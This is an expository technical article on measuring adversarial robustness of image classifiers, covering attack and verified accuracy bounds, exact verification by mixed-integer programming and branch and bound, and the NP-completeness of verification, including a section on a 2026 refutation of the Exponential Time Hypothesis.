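# Measuring adversarial robustness when exact verification is out of reach

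## Robust accuracy and the two bounds on it

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input slightly, in the most damaging way available. Research on it developed around image classifiers. More than a decade ago, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small for a person to notice could make an accurate neural network mislabel a photograph. Researchers have since trained hundreds of networks to withstand such changes, and each network gets a score for how well it does so. A computer can calculate the score exactly for small networks and for some that were trained with this calculation in mind. For the rest, including the most accurate ones, researchers run attacks (automated searches for a harmful change) and count the images on which the search finds nothing. That count can be too high, usually by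 an unknown amount, but never too low.

### Scores and margins

An image classifier takes an image, in the form of a list of $d$ numbers, and returns one of $C$ labels. In the notation of Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, each number lies between 0 and 1, and the network $f$ computes one output score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. These scores are the logits. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. If $y$ is the true class, the margin is the true class's score minus the best of the others:

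$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

A positive margin means a correct prediction. If a photograph of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and less for every other class, the margin is 0.9. If a small change to the pixels lowers the "cat" score to 3.5 and raises the "dog" score to 3.6, the margin becomes −0.1 and the network outputs "dog".

### The perturbation ball

"Small change" needs a definition, and the usual one is a distance. The perturbation ball around an image $x$ is the set of all images within a distance $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) of it. Most work uses the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single number:

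$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^d : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

The condition $x' \in [0,1]^d$ keeps the altered image valid. An adversarial example is any point in the ball that the network misclassifies.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 gives the range from 0 to 1. So $\varepsilon = 8/255$, about 0.031, means that every colour value may go up or down by at most 8 steps. A value of 120 can move to anything from 112 to 128, but a value of 250 can only move between 242 and 255. The limit applies to each value separately, so all of them can change at once, in different directions. Counting whole steps only, each value has up to 17 options, so the ball around a small colour image of 3,072 values contains up to about $10^{3780}$ images.

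The other common distance is $\ell_2$, the ordinary straight-line distance $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$. An $\ell_2$ limit applies to all the values together, so a larger change to one leaves less room to change the others. On the same small image, a limit of 0.5 allows one colour value to change by half its range if the others stay fixed, or all 3,072 to change by about 2.3/255 each.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, describes the usual values of $\varepsilon$ as ones at which the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) notes that a negligible $\varepsilon$ makes the test uninformative, while a large one can produce images whose true label has changed. In the extreme case of an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5, every ball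 contains the same plain grey image, with all pixel values at 0.5. The network can give that image only one label, so images of every other class fail automatically.

### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Nearly all the measurements in this field come from three collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Image | Numbers per image | Classes | Test images | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1 to 0.4 (ℓ∞) |
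| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 10,000 | 2/255 or 8/255 (ℓ∞); 0.5 (ℓ2) |
| ImageNet | usually 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 4/255 (ℓ∞); 3.0 (ℓ2) |

MNIST contains handwritten digits in nearly pure white on black. They stay legible under changes that would spoil a photograph, so MNIST's values of $\varepsilon$ are much larger than the others (0.1 is more than 25 steps out of 255). CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes and distributes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, contains thumbnails of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. ImageNet contains photographs of everyday size. The edition in general use dates from 2012, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that it has 1.2 million training images. Its "test images" are strictly its validation set. There are too many of them for attacks that need a lot of computation, so Croce and colleagues fixed a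 random subset of 5,000 for their leaderboard.

### Robust accuracy

Take $N$ test images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is the share of them that the network classifies correctly at every point of their perturbation ball:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{for all } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x_i): \ \arg\max_c f_c(x') = y_i\big]$$

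The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. An image counts as robust only if the smallest margin anywhere in its ball is positive. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the ball contains only the image itself, so robust accuracy equals accuracy on unaltered images, called clean accuracy. Robust accuracy never rises as $\varepsilon$ grows. An image that the network misclassifies when unaltered does not count as robust at any $\varepsilon$.

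The "for all" is inside the average, so each image is evaluated against its own worst perturbation. If it were outside, the attacker would have to use one perturbation for all the images. This attacker would be much weaker, and the measured accuracy would be the same or higher.

### What a search can settle and what it cannot

A single adversarial example proves that an image is not robust. Anyone can check the example by measuring its distance from the original and running it through the network to see the label. Proving that an image is robust requires an argument about every point in the ball, which an attack does not supply. The most common attack, PGD (projected gradient descent), moves step by step in a direction that raises the network's error and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. A thorough run takes about 1,000 steps per image, according to *Stop Walking in Circles!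 Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025), so it visits only a tiny fraction of the ball's $10^{3780}$ points. Attacks work as often as they do because the steps are well chosen, but a run that finds no adversarial example shows only that the points it visited were harmless.

Attack accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack. It is an upper bound on robust accuracy because it includes every robust image and may also include non-robust images on which the attack failed. A stronger attack lowers the bound towards the true value. Combining several attacks gives a tighter bound than any one of them, because an image is counted only if every attack fails on it. RobustBench's leaderboard lists each network's "best known robust accuracy", which in practice means the lowest accuracy that any attack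 has reached.

The lower bound comes from proofs. Verified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier, a program that reasons about the whole ball at once, has proved that no adversarial example exists. Exact verification ends, given enough time, either in a proof or in an adversarial example. Faster methods replace the network with a simpler approximation that errs on the safe side, and these can end without an answer. In that case, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains, the cause may be that the image is not robust or merely that the approximation was too loose. A failed proof thus settles as little as a failed attack. If the proofs are sound, then

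$$\text{verified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attack accuracy}$$

and the images that make up the difference between the two ends are the unresolved ones, for which nobody has found either an adversarial example or a proof.

The ordering of the two bounds also gives a way to test the software. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), attack accuracy was higher than verified accuracy at every $\varepsilon$. A lower attack accuracy at any $\varepsilon$ would have pointed to an unsound proof or a bug.

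Papers use the term "robust accuracy" for both bounds. Those about attacks and defences routinely use it for attack accuracy, the upper bound, while *Cascading Robustness Verification* uses it for verified accuracy, the lower bound. Papers on networks trained for provability often avoid the ambiguity by reporting clean, verified and attack accuracy side by side, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does. Croce and colleagues leave lower bounds out of their leaderboard, arguing that these are often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks that were not trained to be provable.

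### A worked example with 1,000 images

Here is an invented network, tested on 1,000 images at some fixed $\varepsilon$.

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong on the unaltered image | 120 |
| Correct at first, but an attack found an adversarial example | 310 |
| Proved robust | 430 |
| Unresolved | 140 |

Clean accuracy is 88.0%. The attack found no adversarial examples for the 430 verified images and the 140 unresolved ones, so attack accuracy is 57.0%. Verified accuracy is 43.0%. The network's robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 43.0% and 57.0%, and can't be determined more precisely from the table. If 35 of the unresolved images have adversarial examples that the attack missed, robust accuracy is 53.5%, and attack accuracy overstates it by 3.5 percentage points. The overstatement could be anywhere from zero to 14 points.

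More work narrows the bracket from either side. If a better attack breaks 20 of the 140 unresolved images and a slower verifier proves 50 more robust, the bracket becomes 48.0% to 55.0%, with 70 images still unresolved. For a large network, verification is usually unavailable. All 570 images that survived the original attack are then unresolved, the lower bound is zero, and the published score is the upper bound, 57.0%.

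The bracket applies only to these 1,000 images. Treating 57.0% as an estimate for all images of the same kind adds a sampling error of about 3 points either way. Testing more images would reduce this error, but not the error from adversarial examples that the attack misses.

The gap between the two bounds varies a good deal in practice. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) ran an exact verifier on two MNIST networks with the same architecture at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, allowing up to 20 minutes of solving time per image. They resolved all 10,000 test images for one network and found a robust accuracy of exactly 95.62%. For the other, which was trained differently, 300 images remained unresolved, so they could only establish that its robust accuracy was between 92.79% and 95.79%.

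### Random noise and average distance

Accuracy under random noise can be high even when robust accuracy is near zero. Robust accuracy requires the label to stay right under every perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$, while accuracy under noise is an average over many random perturbations of that size. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy under noise and under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. A network with ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 94.85%. Among the images it classified correctly, 97.64% of copies with uniform noise of up to 0.03 per value kept the right label, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0%. A second network, trained on PGD's adversarial examples, scored only slightly higher under the noise, at 99.63%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.34%.

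A linear classifier with margin $m(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ shows where the difference comes from. An opponent who knows the weights can shift each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Under uniform noise, the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so the typical shift is only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2/3}$. With $d$ weights of equal size, the opponent's shift is $\sqrt{3d}$ times larger, which is 96 times for CIFAR-10 and 672 times for ImageNet. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that the gap for linear classifiers grows as the square root of $d$. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the bounds to nonlinear classifiers and reports gaps that are typically of that order for state-of-the-art networks.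 Scores for blur, fog and similar corruptions are also averages over changes that no opponent chose, so they belong with random noise here.

The other closely related measure is the mean smallest adversarial distance. For each image, let $r(x)$ be the distance to the nearest misclassified input. Robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is the share of images with $r(x) > \varepsilon$. The mean of $r$ is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't capture the curve's shape. Suppose one network has $r = 6/255$ on every image, while another has $2/255$ on half of them and $10/255$ on the rest. The means are equal, but the curves cross. At $\varepsilon = 4/255$ the first network has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%, while at $8/255$ the first has 0% and the second still has 50%. Scionis and colleagues found such crossings between published defences on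 both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though they too had to estimate the curves with attacks.

An exact verifier can find $r(x)$ by binary search, checking at each step whether a ball of a given size is safe. An attack can only return the distance to the closest adversarial example it found, which is never less than $r(x)$. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) averages these distances over only the correctly classified images on which the attack succeeded, so an attack that fails on the hardest images can have a smaller mean than a better attack that succeeds on them at a large distance. The comparison omits PGD because PGD looks for any adversarial example inside a ball of fixed size and doesn't try to find a close one.

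## How exact verification works and why it is hard

An exact verifier has to show that the margin stays positive throughout the perturbation ball. The ball contains far too many images to test one by one, so verifiers use the structure of the network instead. Most verifiers work on networks whose hidden units are ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU takes an input $z$, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs $\max(0, z)$. Everything else in such a network is linear. Tjeng and colleagues point out that convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear too, so this approach applies to many ordinary image classifiers.

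### Linear pieces

A ReLU is on when its input is positive, and it then passes that input through unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The inputs that share one on/off pattern across all the ReLUs form a region with flat sides. Within each region, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so the margin is a linear function of the pixels.

A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand. Let the original input be $x = 0$, let the ball run from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

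$$f(x) = 0.6 - \max(0, x) + \max(0, 2x - 1)$$

| Range of x | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | off | off | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 to 0.5 | on | off | 0.6 − x | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | on | on | x − 0.4 | 0.1 |

The smallest margin in the ball is 0.1, at $x = 0.5$, so the network is robust here. The fourth pattern, with the first ReLU off and the second on, would need an $x$ below 0 and above 0.5, so no input produces it.

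Minimising a linear function over a region with flat sides is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. A simple exact method is therefore to solve one linear program per pattern and check whether any minimum is negative. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the search for an adversarial example as a search through patterns rather than through images. But $N$ ReLUs have up to $2^N$ patterns. The two MNIST networks compared in the previous section have 4,804 ReLUs each, which allows up to about $10^{1446}$ patterns.

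### One ReLU as a set of linear constraints

Tjeng and colleagues write the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variables are the pixels of the altered image and the input and output of every unit. An $\ell_\infty$ ball is a set of linear constraints because it gives each pixel a minimum and maximum value. The weighted sums are also linear constraints, so only the ReLUs have to be converted into that form.

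Suppose that somewhere in the ball a ReLU's input $z$ is negative and somewhere else it is positive, and that it always lies between a lower bound $l < 0$ and an upper bound $u > 0$. Tjeng and colleagues add a binary variable $a$ and replace the equation $y = \max(0, z)$ with

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

If $a = 0$, the third constraint becomes $y \le 0$, which together with $y \ge 0$ gives $y = 0$. The second constraint then requires $z \le 0$, so the ReLU is in the "off" state. The last constraint becomes $0 \le z - l$, which already holds. If $a = 1$, the last constraint becomes $y \le z$, which together with $y \ge z$ gives $y = z$. The first constraint then requires $z \ge 0$, so the ReLU is in the "on" state. The third constraint becomes $y \le u$, which already holds. The five conditions therefore describe the ReLU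 exactly. For the first ReLU of the small network, where $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, they are $y \ge 0$, $y \ge x$, $y \le a$ and $y \le x + 1 - a$, with $a$ equal to 0 or 1.

A solver then minimises the margin subject to all the constraints. In a classifier with ten classes, the margin contains a maximum over the nine wrong classes. Tjeng and colleagues remove every class whose score provably can't be the highest anywhere in the ball, then encode the maximum over the remaining wrong classes with more binary variables. The alternative is to solve a separate problem for each wrong class.

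### Stable ReLUs and the price of loose bounds

The encoding is correct for any valid $l$ and $u$, but the solving time depends heavily on how tight they are. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU is on throughout the ball and $y = z$. If $u \le 0$, it is always off and $y = 0$. In both cases the unit is stable and needs no binary variable. Each unstable ReLU, with $l < 0 < u$, doubles the number of patterns the solver may have to consider. A loose bound can make a stable ReLU look unstable, and it also loosens the bounds on all later units that depend on that ReLU.

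Interval arithmetic is the way to get bounds that takes the least computation. It goes through the network layer by layer and, for each weighted sum, adds the lowest possible values of the terms to get a lower bound and the highest to get an upper bound. In the small network, the first ReLU's input runs from −1 to 1 and the second's from −3 to 1, so both are unstable and both outputs lie between 0 and 1. The margin is therefore at least $0.6 - 1 + 0 = -0.4$. This bound is well below the true minimum of 0.1 because it combines two outputs that can't occur together. The first output equals 1 only at $x = 1$, and the second equals 0 only when $x \le 0.5$.

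A better bound comes from keeping the constraints and dropping the requirement that $a$ be a whole number. If $a$ may take any value from 0 to 1, eliminating it from the constraints leaves

$$\max(0, z) \;\le\; y \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

On a graph of $y$ against $z$, this is a triangle. Its lower edges are the ReLU itself, and its upper edge is the straight line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. The relaxed problem is a linear program. It allows every combination of values that the real network can produce and some that it can't, so its minimum is never above the true one.

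In the small network the upper edge for the first ReLU is $(x + 1)/2$. The first output enters the margin with a minus sign, so the minimum takes it as large as the triangle permits, and it takes the second output as small as possible. The relaxed margin is

$$0.6 - \frac{x + 1}{2} + \max(0, 2x - 1)$$

which is smallest at $x = 0.5$, where it equals −0.15. The real first output there is 0.5, but the relaxation allows 0.75, and this difference of 0.25 is the whole error. The bound has improved from −0.4 to −0.15 and still proves nothing, since it is negative.

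Loose values of $l$ and $u$ would have made the relaxed minimum far worse. If the bounds on the first ReLU's input were −10 and 10, the exact encoding would still be correct, but the triangle's upper edge would be $(x + 10)/2$ and the relaxed minimum would fall to −4.65.

Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on an MNIST network at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, spending 3.4 seconds computing bounds and less than 0.1 seconds solving the main problem. When they computed the bounds over all valid images rather than only those in the ball, the average rose to 58 seconds. They also tried replacing each pair of bounds, $l$ and $u$, with a symmetric pair, $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is the larger of $-l$ and $u$. A symmetric pair never shows that a ReLU is stable, and the average rose to about 4,600 seconds.

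The verifier also saves time by computing interval bounds first and solving linear programs for tighter ones only where the sign of a ReLU's input is still uncertain. Once a ReLU is known to be always on or always off, a tighter bound on its input would not improve the encoding. Without this ordering, the same task took 7.8 seconds per image.

### Branch and bound

When the relaxed bound is negative, branch and bound divides the problem into parts on which the relaxation is tighter. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general algorithm and shows that several earlier exact verifiers are special cases of it.

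1. Start a list of open subproblems with a single entry, the whole ball.
2. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem, because it contains no adversarial example.
3. If the bound is not positive, run some point of the subproblem through the real network. The point at which the relaxation reached its minimum is a natural choice. If the real margin is negative there, stop and return the point as an adversarial example.
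4. Otherwise split the subproblem in two, for instance by choosing an unstable ReLU and requiring it to be off in one part and on in the other. Add both parts to the list.
5. Go back to step 2. If the list is empty, the image is robust.

In the small network, the relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.15 on the margin over the whole ball, which it reaches at $x = 0.5$. The bound is negative, so it doesn't prove robustness, but the real margin at that point is 0.1, so the point isn't an adversarial example either. The verifier therefore splits on the first ReLU, which here means splitting on the sign of $x$.

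In the "off" part, $x$ runs from −1 to 0 and the first output is 0. The second ReLU's input lies between −3 and −1, so it is also stable and outputs 0, and the margin is 0.6 throughout. In the "on" part, $x$ runs from 0 to 1 and the first output is exactly $x$, so it needs no triangle. The second ReLU is still unstable, but its output enters the margin with a plus sign, so only the lower edges of its triangle matter, and those are exact. The bound is the minimum of $0.6 - x + \max(0, 2x - 1)$, which is 0.1. Both parts have positive bounds, so one split is enough to prove the network robust.

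If the constant in $f$ were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the relaxed bound for the whole ball would be −0.35, again at $x = 0.5$. The real margin there would be −0.1, so the verifier would return $x = 0.5$ as an adversarial example without splitting.

The procedure always finishes, given enough time. Each split on a ReLU removes one unstable unit, and when none is left the relaxation is exact. In the worst case, the search tree has $2^N$ leaves for $N$ unstable ReLUs, and each leaf requires solving a linear program. Discarding subproblems early reduces this work. In a network with 100 unstable ReLUs, a bound that turns positive after 10 splits removes the need to check up to $2^{90}$ activation patterns.

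The number of splits a proof needs depends on the bounds. If the verifier used interval arithmetic on the small network and cut the range of $x$ in half at each step, the part from 0 to 1 would still have a bound of −0.4. The proof would take five splits and end with six intervals, the narrowest close to $x = 0.5$. Each of those bounds takes less computation than a linear program, so neither method is clearly better in general. Some proofs need no splits. Bunel and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and the output $y = -\max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, -x_1 - x_2)$, where the verifier must prove that $y > -5$. Interval arithmetic gives only $y \ge -8$, but the triangles give $y \ge -4$, which is the exact minimum.

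Splitting the input range works when there are few inputs. An image has thousands, and halving the range of one pixel usually changes little. Splitting on ReLUs suits images better, but then the verifier has to choose which ReLU to split on. Bunel and colleagues developed a rule for this choice that takes little computation and is based on the network's structure. They report that in some cases their methods were almost a hundred times faster than the best earlier ones.

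Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is one of the earlier verifiers that fit the scheme. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. It starts by letting the variables violate the ReLU equations, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only when repeated repairs fail. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs.

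### NP-completeness

Better bounds and better choices of which ReLU to split reduce the number of splits on many networks, but complexity theory makes it very unlikely that any method is fast on every network. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether such algorithms exist is the P versus NP question, and most complexity theorists expect that they don't.

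Katz and colleagues state that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one given set of linear constraints and whose output satisfies another. If the input constraints describe the perturbation ball and the output constraint is "class $j$ scores at least as high as the true class", the problem is to decide whether an adversarial example exists. A "yes" answer can have a short certificate, but robustness is a "no" answer, and no known kind of certificate for it is always short. A proof by branch and bound, for example, may have to list a huge number of discarded subproblems.

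The hardness half of the proof turns a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not $x_2$" is $1 - x_2$. A clause with the three terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ fails only if all three are 0, so the quantity

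$$\max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

is 0 when the clause holds and 1 when it fails. One ReLU computes it.

A network's inputs are real numbers, however, and an input of 0.5 is neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues added two ReLUs per input to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that these ReLUs don't exclude anything. They repaired the construction with the function $|x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$, which two ReLUs can also compute. On the range from 0 to 1, this function equals zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$.

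These pieces can be assembled directly into a robustness question. Take a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, and define the margin

$$f(x) = \sum_{\text{clauses}} \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\tfrac12 - \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right|\right)$$

Suppose every coordinate of the original input is 0.5 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so that the ball covers 0 to 1 in each coordinate. The margin at the original input is $n/2$, so the prediction there is correct. Neither sum can be negative. The second is zero only if every $x_i$ is 0 or 1, and the first is then zero only if every clause holds. So the margin reaches zero somewhere in the ball if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. An exact verifier that ran in polynomial time on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

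The other half of the proof, membership in NP, also needed a repair. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange objected that this proof did not show that an input with a manageable number of digits always exists, so they used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs instead. Given a pattern, one can check with a single linear program whether any input fits it. Trying every pattern therefore takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, however many inputs the network has.

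Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem remains NP-complete even with a single hidden layer and a single output. Their first proof used some hidden units that pass their input through unchanged, and the expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the hardness result to networks with only ReLUs. The hardness result closest to the $\ell_\infty$ ball case is in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017), which shows that finding the perturbation that maximises the network's loss is NP-hard when each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit.

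### Approximating the smallest adversarial distance

Many NP-hard problems become easy if an approximate answer is good enough. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, asked whether this is true of computing the smallest adversarial distance $r_0$. A program with approximation ratio $\alpha$ would return a radius $r$ with a guarantee that no adversarial example lies closer than $r$ and that $r_0$ is at most $\alpha r$.

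They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an approximation ratio of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$ for the $\ell_1$ distance on networks with $n$ neurons, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The proof converts the set-cover problem, for which the same limit was already known, into a network. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9.2, so the theorem rules out even quite crude guarantees.

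The result covers only the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, and not the $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ distances that most robustness scores use. It also concerns guarantees that hold for every network, and the same paper shows that much better guarantees are possible for particular networks. On small networks for which Reluplex could compute the exact distance, the fast methods of Weng and colleagues certified radii within a factor of two to three of it and ran more than 10,000 times faster.

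### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size as the size grows. The proof uses networks built from 3-SAT formulas, which nobody would train, and the theorem doesn't predict how long a verifier will take on a trained network. Katz and colleagues expected their own program to perform poorly in the worst case, but in their experiments many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more.

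Tjeng and colleagues' measurements on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ show that a network's size does little to determine how hard it is to verify. In the table, "certified" means the network was trained so that a particular verifier can prove it robust, and "adversarial" means it was trained on adversarial examples, here generated by PGD. The counts of unstable ReLUs are averages over the test images.

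| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | certified | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

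The first two rows show the two networks from the previous section. Adversarial training left more than four times as many unstable ReLUs as certified training did, and verification took nearly 40 times as long. The true difference in time is probably larger, because the solver ran out of time on 300 images for the second network. The network with 500 ReLUs took longer to verify than the one with 48,064.

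The number of unstable ReLUs also only partly explains verification time. The large convolutional network and the 500-ReLU network have about 300 unstable ReLUs each, but their times differ by a factor of almost seven. Before the main search began, the verifier could rule out an average of 6.9 of the nine wrong classes for the convolutional network and none for the 500-ReLU network.

Without good bounds, a search couldn't handle even the easy cases. With 121 unstable ReLUs there are up to $2.7 \times 10^{36}$ patterns, but the verifier needed only a few seconds. The median number of search-tree nodes it explored on that network was zero, because the bounds alone were usually enough to give an answer. Whether an exact verifier can handle a given network depends mainly on how many ReLUs its bounds leave unstable and how quickly splitting makes the remaining bounds positive. In large accurate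 networks, many ReLUs stay unstable and splitting improves the bounds slowly, but this is an empirical observation and doesn't follow from NP-completeness.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would mean only that NP-complete problems take more than polynomial time. To show how much more, complexity theorists often relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on some formulas with $n$ variables.

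The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that beats the bound, with a machine-checked proof. Lance Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog that he writes with Bill Gasarch. For formulas with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, it is

$$(n + m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

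The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, so for any constant $c > 0$ it eventually falls below $cn$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, which is also machine-checked.

Verification is NP-complete whether or not the hypothesis holds. The conversion from 3-SAT to a network still works, and the new running time remains far above polynomial. The main theorem of Weng and colleagues is also unaffected, because it assumes only P ≠ NP.

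The usual argument that verification must take exponential time, however, depends on the hypothesis, which is now known to be false. The argument uses the conversion above, which produces a network with $m + 2n$ ReLUs. If the hypothesis were true, 3-SAT would need exponential time even when the number of clauses is only proportional to $n$, so exact verification would need time exponential in the number of ReLUs on some networks. Weng and colleagues published a claim of this type, Corollary 3.2, which says that, under the hypothesis, no algorithm achieves the $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$ ratio in time $2^{o(n^c)}$, for some fixed $c$ between 0 and 1. The corollary no longer gives any reason to believe its conclusion, although Fortnow points out that implications of the hypothesis could still be true.

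The refutation doesn't supply a faster verifier. The new algorithm solves 3-SAT and its relatives with longer clauses, but Fortnow explains that it gives nothing new for NP problems such as Subset Sum or the Travelling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a trained network has the same problem, because the formula would have to encode the arithmetic on every weight, bit by bit. Fortnow credits Bernardo Subercaseaux with a general consequence for problems in NP. If checking a guessed certificate takes $T$ steps, a computer can find the answer without guessing in slightly less than exponential time in $T$. For verification, $T$ includes solving a linear program over the whole network, so it is much larger than $N$, the number of unstable ReLUs, and the $2^N$ of branch and bound is already lower.

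Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. At a million variables, $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ (with logarithms to base 2) is still 0.97, before any constant factor. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the original paper's parameters, that the version with the best bound simply tries every assignment on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people use in practice.

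P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that both Anthropic and OpenAI had by then proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that doesn't settle the original question. A proof that P ≠ NP would make both hardness results unconditional. A proof that P = NP would mean that a polynomial-time verifier exists, but the polynomial could be so large that branch and bound would still be faster on every network anyone wants to check.

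## How far exact verification reaches on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Exact verification has worked on some CIFAR-10 networks, although the common saying that it ends at MNIST is roughly right for the most accurate networks. By 2019, Tjeng and colleagues had applied their mixed-integer verifier to two CIFAR-10 networks and resolved more than 99.6% of the test images for each, with solving time limited to 20 minutes per image.

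| | Small convolutional network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 2/255 | 8/255 |
| ReLUs | 6,244 | 107,496 |
| Unstable ReLUs (mean) | 371 | 1,906 |
| Mean time per image | 22 s | 15 s |
| Clean accuracy | 60.86% | 27.07% |
| Robust accuracy | 49.80% to 50.16% | 22.40% to 22.71% |

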